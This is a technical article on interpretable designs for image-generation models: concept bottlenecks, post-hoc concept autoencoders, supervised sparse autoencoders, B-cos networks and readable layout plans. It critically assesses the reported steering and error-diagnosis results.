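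Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that an edit removed a model's ability to draw cats or only makes the model avoid drawing them. If a test would show no cats 99% of the time after removal and 96% of the time after avoidance, a result with no cats raises the probability of removal only from 50% to 50.8%. More pictures from similar prompts would show more precisely how rare cats are, but would still do little to distinguish removal from avoidance. Shi, Wei and colleagues found in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) that edited models could still produce some suppressed objects, but showed limited recovery of most styles.

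An ordinary denoiser has no known set of units that an engineer can check to see whether it still represents cats. The engineer therefore has to rely on test pictures, and if no cats appear in them, that is good evidence about the tested prompts but only weak evidence about what the weights can still produce.

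## Building models with interpretable components

Designers can build a concept bottleneck into a generator before training starts, which gives it units that an engineer can read. Ismail and colleagues did this in 2024 for diffusion models, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design that generates an image in a single pass. Later designs build on theirs.

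### How the layer works

In the U-Net, the layer sits just after the middle block, whose output is $h$. For each named concept $i$, such as "red", a small network turns $h$ into two vectors, $w_i^+$ for a picture with the concept and $w_i^-$ for a picture without it. Another small network reads both and estimates the probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present. The layer then passes on a mixture:

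$$w_i=\hat c_i\,w_i^+ +(1-\hat c_i)\,w_i^-$$

Suppose the two vectors for "red" are $(2,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and the estimated probability is 0.9. The layer then passes on $(1.8,1)$. To remove the red, an engineer replaces 0.9 with 0, without having to search for a direction or guess how far to move along it. The layer now passes on $(0,1)$, and the rest of the U-Net uses that vector.

A list of concepts can't describe a whole picture, so the layer also passes on a vector $u$, the *unknown channel*, for everything that isn't on the list. Training minimises three losses together:

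$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{concept}}+\beta\,L_{\text{orth}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the generator's ordinary loss. $L_{\text{concept}}$ compares each probability with a label for the training picture. If the picture contains red, this term adds $-\log\hat c_i$, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. $L_{\text{orth}}$ is the average absolute cosine similarity between $u$ and the named vectors. It discourages the unknown channel from carrying a copy of "red", which later layers could use to draw red however the engineer set the named unit.

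### How well the units steer a picture

To test the layer, Ismail and colleagues first trained classifiers on real photographs. They then generated pictures until they had 1,000 in which the classifier found a given concept absent, switched the concept on, generated the pictures again and counted how many contained it. For comparison, they steered diffusion models with ordinary (classifier-free) guidance and with classifier guidance, which follows the gradients of a separate classifier.

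| Diffusion model steered by | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Classifier guidance | 2.1% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |

The bottleneck succeeded 5.5 to 7 times as often as guidance on birds and about twice as often on faces. None of these diffusion results reaches the improvement of up to 10 times claimed in the paper's summary. As the number of concepts grew, one GAN method's success rate fell from 9.2% to 1.2%, but guidance in diffusion models lost only one or two percentage points. Ismail and colleagues stress that other methods get much worse with more concepts, which is true of the GAN method but not of guidance.

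The bottleneck's success rate was also low in absolute terms, at 15% or less. The ten bird concepts and the first eight face concepts were the ones most evenly split between present and absent in the data. A good model should therefore show each of them in about half of its pictures, so generating a new picture from a different seed would probably produce a missing concept more often than the bottleneck did. A new seed also changes the bird or person, so the bottleneck is worth using only if it keeps the rest of the picture the same, which the test didn't measure.

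Ismail and colleagues got much higher figures in a smaller check, where they changed two concepts in each of 50 pictures and judged by eye whether the result matched. It did in 96% of cases for a diffusion model trained on coloured digits and in 87% for a variational autoencoder trained on faces. The two face concepts were "male" and "smiling", for which the same kind of autoencoder succeeded only 14% and 19% of the time in the classifier test. Perhaps the check by eye included pictures that already had the requested property.

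The bottleneck layer barely reduced image quality. On 64-by-64-pixel faces, the FID (lower is better) was 9.3 with the layer and 9.1 without it. The largest diffusion test used 155 concepts, covering artistic styles, famous people and fictional characters, at 256 by 256 pixels. Ismail and colleagues show pictures from this model in several styles but report no success rate.

### What the named concepts leave out

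When Ismail and colleagues removed the unknown channel from their GAN, its FID rose to 44.1. They don't report the FID of the same GAN with the channel, but their other models scored about 9 on the same kind of faces, and they call the loss of quality large. Steering success also fell, from 25.6% to 16.5%.

A rough count shows that the named concepts can't fully specify an image. Forty yes-or-no answers carry only 40 bits, enough to distinguish about a trillion kinds of face, while a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. Two pictures can match on all 40 answers and still differ in pose, lighting, background and the exact shape of the nose, so the generator needs another source for those details.

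Any channel that carries this extra information can also carry information about a named concept, which changing the concept's own vector then fails to control. This problem is called *leakage*, and the orthogonality loss protects only weakly against it. If the vector for "red" is $(\hat c,0)$ and the unknown channel is $(0,\hat c)$, the two are perpendicular and the loss is zero, yet the unknown channel contains an exact copy of the probability. Setting the vector for "red" to $(0,0)$ does not change the copy. The named vectors can leak too, because the network computes $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ from $h$ anew for every picture, so the vectors for "red" may also contain information about the pose.

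In a U-Net, the skip connections provide a further route. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a later diffusion model with a concept bottleneck, in which the second half of the network, $g$, computes its prediction from two inputs:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c')=g(h_{\text{post}},\,s)$$

The vector $h_{\text{post}}$ comes from the bottleneck after the engineer sets the concepts to $c'$, and $s$ stands for the features that the skip connections carry around the bottleneck. Setting "red" to zero doesn't remove any red in $s$, which may be one reason steering diffusion models through a bottleneck so often failed.

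A classifier can be designed to close every such route. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the concept layer with a written caption and train the classifier on the caption alone, so it can't use any visual feature the caption doesn't mention. This is harder to do with a generator, which has to draw details that a classifier can ignore, such as the folds of a scarf. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) warns that textual descriptions may miss the visual nuances needed to reproduce a picture.

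An engineer can still learn something from a bottleneck that leaks. If the fur is red and the unit for "red" has a value of only 0.05, the colour probably came through an unnamed route, and the engineer has to search the rest of the network as they would in any other model.

### Labels and planted errors

Only some of the training pictures need concept labels. In a GAN trained on faces, steering worked as well with labels for about 20% of the pictures as with labels for all of them. For a data set of a billion pictures, that would still mean labelling 200 million, so software would have to label them, and its errors would become part of the model's concepts.

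Labels allow a check that an ordinary denoiser lacks. When Ismail and colleagues trained models on randomly shuffled labels, accuracy on held-out pictures never rose above chance, while models with correct labels learned the concepts. A developer can therefore find out during training that a model hasn't learned "red".

They also tried to show that a bottleneck helps explain a mistake. Text-to-image models often draw water in a cup that should be empty. The team added such pictures to the training data with the label "empty" and swapped the labels of the painters Thomas Kinkade and Van Gogh. They then trained a diffusion model with four concepts (the two painters, "empty" and "cup"). Switching on "empty" and "Thomas Kinkade" produced a cup with something in it, in Van Gogh's style, which pointed to the faulty labels.

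The demonstration is less convincing than it sounds because the team planted both errors and chose concepts that matched them, so the bottleneck had a unit for each error. An engineer could also have noticed the swapped painters in an ordinary text-to-image model by typing "Thomas Kinkade" and looking at the result.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished model

Training a model from scratch to get named units takes a lot of computation. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead insert a small autoencoder into a trained generator without changing the generator's weights. For a diffusion model producing 256-by-256-pixel faces, this took 29.5 hours on one graphics card, compared with 240 hours for Ismail and colleagues' method.

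The autoencoder's encoder turns an activation into a short list, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. The list holds two scores for each yes-or-no concept, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", and 40 numbers without names. Training has three aims:

- The rebuilt activation should lead to the same picture as the original.
- The scores should agree with a classifier's labels for the generated picture.
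- When the training program swaps the two scores for a concept, the picture should change accordingly.

The generator makes its own training pictures, so this stage requires no photographs, but the results still depend on good labels. When classifiers trained for the purpose labeled the pictures from a GAN trained on faces, the scores were right 86% of the time and steering succeeded in 40% of cases. When all the labels came from CLIP, those figures fell to 67% and 21%.

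To steer a picture, an engineer can swap two scores and let the decoder rebuild the activation. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried going around the decoder. They look for a small change $\delta$ to the activation $a$ that makes the encoder $E$ report the desired concepts $c^*$:

$$E(a+\delta)\approx c^*,\qquad |\delta_j|\le 0.1\ \text{for every entry } j$$

A *concept controller* reduces this further by keeping only an encoder, which reads the concepts but passes nothing on to later layers. The table gives the share of successful changes in diffusion models:

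| | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues' bottleneck | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
| Autoencoder, swapped scores | 25.8% | 23.1% | 23.6% |
| Autoencoder, optimised activation | 37.3% | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| Concept controller, optimised activation | 45.4% | 41.8% | 41.3% |

Steering worked best with the concept controller, which amounts to a probe combined with a method for adjusting the activation until the probe produces the desired output. The controller isn't a bottleneck, and Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that it gives up the built-in interpretability. On this evidence, steering benefited from knowing how to read a concept, not from forcing the model's information through named units.

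The figures in the first row come from the 2024 paper, because Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't reproduce them with the released code. They also point out that the measure ignores side effects, so a face that starts smiling counts as a success even if its hair changes colour.

In diffusion models, the autoencoder runs only below noise level 400 of 1,000. Above that, the picture is too noisy for it to predict the concepts, so the original model runs without it. This limits repair, because Tinaz and colleagues found that a model settles the composition in its early, noisier steps. An engineer could read the named units only after the model had placed the scarf.

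Some of the unnamed numbers also represented concepts that people have names for. In the version built on a GAN, Kulkarni and colleagues looked at the pictures that most strongly activated each unnamed number and found numbers that responded to sunglasses and to earrings. Researchers label the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder the same way, so they still have to do some of the interpretation after building this kind of model.

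### Sparse autoencoders trained with concept labels

Researchers can use labelled examples to tie a sparse autoencoder's features to chosen concepts, instead of naming whatever features it learns. *CASL* starts with an ordinary sparse autoencoder for a U-Net's activations, then uses labelled examples to align some of its units with chosen concepts and checks the result by intervening. *AlignSAE* (2025), which was tested on factual recall and reasoning tasks, reserves slots for named concepts from the start. It also keeps 10,000 or 100,000 unnamed features to account for everything else, so this design needs an unknown channel too.

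El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, do without unnamed features by restricting themselves to prompts they wrote. They composed about 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "holding a gun", and collected the vectors that the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced for them. Each concept gets a block of ten numbers. The block is zero in prompts without the concept and has the same learned values in every prompt with it. Training adjusts the blocks $Y$ and a matrix $W$ to rebuild the prompt vectors $X$ by minimising

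$$\|X-W\,\sigma(Y)\|$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. To change brown hair to blond, the engineer clears one block, fills in the other and passes the rebuilt vectors to the denoiser. This worked in all of the more than 50 pictures that the team inspected, including combinations of hair, eyes and setting that the training prompts had never contained. Other parts of the picture sometimes changed as well, and the team suspects that hair colour is an easy case.

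The result helps only modestly with correcting mistakes. The edit changes only what the denoiser receives, so typing "blond" in the prompt would probably have the same effect. If the prompt vectors correctly describe a white bunny in a red scarf and the denoiser mixes up the colours, these blocks contain nothing to correct. The method also can't yet take a prompt from a user, because that requires an encoder, which El Harzli and colleagues describe but didn't train.

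### Accounting for every word with B-cos networks

Another approach constrains the arithmetic of the whole network, so that its output splits into contributions from the words of the prompt. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, did this by replacing the layers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's U-Net. A B-cos unit with weights $w$ responds to an input $x$ with

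$$|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w\cdot x$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length one. Take $B=2$ and an input of length one. If the cosine is 0.9, the response is 0.81, and if it is 0.1, the response is only 0.01. The unit responds strongly only when its weights resemble the input, which makes the weights easier to interpret.

The units also have no constant term, so for any given input a whole stack of them is equivalent to a single matrix, $f(x)=W(x)\,x$. The matrix differs from one input to the next, but for a particular picture it shows how much each word contributed. Bernold and colleagues add up the contribution of word $i$ over all pixels and colour channels and divide by the total:

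$$S_i=\frac{\big|\sum W(x)_i\,x_i\big|}{\sum_j\big|\sum W(x)_j\,x_j\big|}$$

The model's training set contained 100,000 pictures of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins, at 64 by 64 pixels. On average, "flamingo" received 27.8% of the relevance in the captions that contained it, and "penguin" 17.1%, while "a" received 3.0%. When prompted for a shark, the model drew none, and "shark" received 0.18%. A program could use such a low score to flag a missing object and generate the picture again.

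A single shark is weak evidence for that use, especially from a model whose training pictures were chosen for five other objects. The score also measures a word's influence, not whether the model used the word correctly. Bernold and colleagues note that a word can have high relevance even when the model gets its meaning wrong, and suggest that their model may associate "flamingo" with purple. If "red" coloured the fur instead of the scarf, its score could be just as high as in a correct picture. A map of the word's contribution to each pixel would show where the red went, but the network has no named units that would help explain why.

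The constraint also lowers image quality. When the model was trained to predict the noise, as most diffusion models are, it made better pictures, but its explanations were untrustworthy. A penguin rebuilt from the contributions had a bright blue beak and feet instead of orange ones. Training the model to predict the finished picture gave contributions that closely reproduced the image, but the images were worse.

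### Plans that people can read

Designers can also leave the network as it is and have a written plan produced before the image is drawn. In *Spatial Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a language model turns the request into a list of visible objects, each with a box on a canvas of 1,000 by 1,000 units. It must first work out anything implicit in the request, so "5 apples minus 2" becomes "3 apples". If the picture shows five apples, an engineer can check the plan to see whether the language model or the diffusion model made the mistake.

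The plan is useful for this only if the image generator follows it. In *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested whether the generator does so in GoT-R1, which writes a plan listing objects, colours and bounding boxes before it draws. GoT-R1 is an autoregressive model, not a diffusion model. The plan arranged the objects correctly for 79.7% of 192 prompts such as "a cat on the left of a dog". The pictures followed the planned arrangement about 94% of the time, so most of the wrong pictures came from wrong plans.

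The plans also revealed a pattern in the model's mistakes. It planned correctly for 98% of the prompts with "on the left of" but only about 54% of those with "on the right of", even when both described the same layout. The model seems biased toward placing whatever the prompt mentions first at the top left. Finding this bias inside an unlabelled network would take far more work.

Gonuguntla then changed the plans and drew the pictures again, using 300 prompts:

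| Change to the plan | Objects in the requested arrangement |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Boxes moved to match the prompt | 85.7% |
| New plan with correct, well-separated boxes | 88.3% |
| The two boxes swapped | 47.7% |
| Plan deleted | 45.3% |

Moving the boxes is a simple geometric correction that needs no training. In a separate comparison, checking each plan and rewriting the bad ones also raised accuracy, from 77.3% to 82.3%. Rewriting a plan took about 5 seconds, compared with 18 for drawing a picture. These repairs matter less when the planner is better. In a larger version of GoT-R1, 89.3% of plans passed the check on the first attempt, and repairing the rest gained only about two points, which wasn't statistically significant.

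Editing only part of a plan can introduce errors into the image. When Gonuguntla swapped the boxes without changing the accompanying sentences, some images contained duplicated or merged objects, including a cross between a man and a giraffe.

How the model uses the boxes remains unknown. They received only about 0.7% of the attention from the picture to the prompt and plan, and the amount hardly predicted whether a picture would be right. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) describes a similar system in which each region of the picture attends most to its own label in the layout. That is reassuring, but this evidence has the same weakness as other attention maps and doesn't explain how the model draws the object that a label names.

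Diffusion models may not follow plans as closely. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GLIGEN, which also receives a layout, often put objects in the wrong place, although most of the layouts were right.

### Named fields in the prompts of large models

No published text-to-image model of current size appears to have a concept bottleneck inside its denoiser. Developers have instead put named concepts into the prompt. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes training captions with set fields for subjects, background, lighting, camera viewpoint and so on. One field holds details that fit nowhere else, like the unknown channel in a concept bottleneck, but in words that a person can read.

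In the most careful test, Chen, Deng and colleagues at ByteDance (*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, 2026) trained Qwen-Image on structured prompts that describe the whole scene, list each object with its properties and bounding box, and state how the objects relate. A language model writes the structured prompt from the user's request. As a control, they trained the same image model and language model on the same pictures for just as long, but with prompts in ordinary prose.

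The structured version scored 72.5 on GenEval2, a newer version of the GenEval benchmark, while the prose version scored 56.2 and Qwen-Image with its official prompt rewriter scored 52.8. These scores are geometric means, so they drop sharply when a picture gets any part of the prompt wrong. Chen, Deng and colleagues caution that their structured prompts contain more information and are better organised, so the named fields may not account for all of the improvement. Longer prose captions hardly helped, because they mostly elaborated on the same content.

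The fields also give a repair program something specific to change. After each picture, a judge lists what is wrong, and the language model revises the matching fields, for instance by adding a missing support under an object or moving a box. The system needed an average of 2.31 rounds out of a maximum of eight, and a separate judge's score for the pictures' structure rose from 7.60 to 8.26 out of 10. The experiment varied the number of rounds but not the format of the prompt, so it doesn't show how much easier the fields make the repair.

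The denoiser is no easier to interpret than before. It still receives vectors from a text encoder, and nothing forces a field to control only the object it describes. If the fields describe the fur as white and the scarf as red but the bunny comes out red, the engineer can rule out the language model that wrote them, but still has to find out what went wrong in the text encoder or the denoiser.
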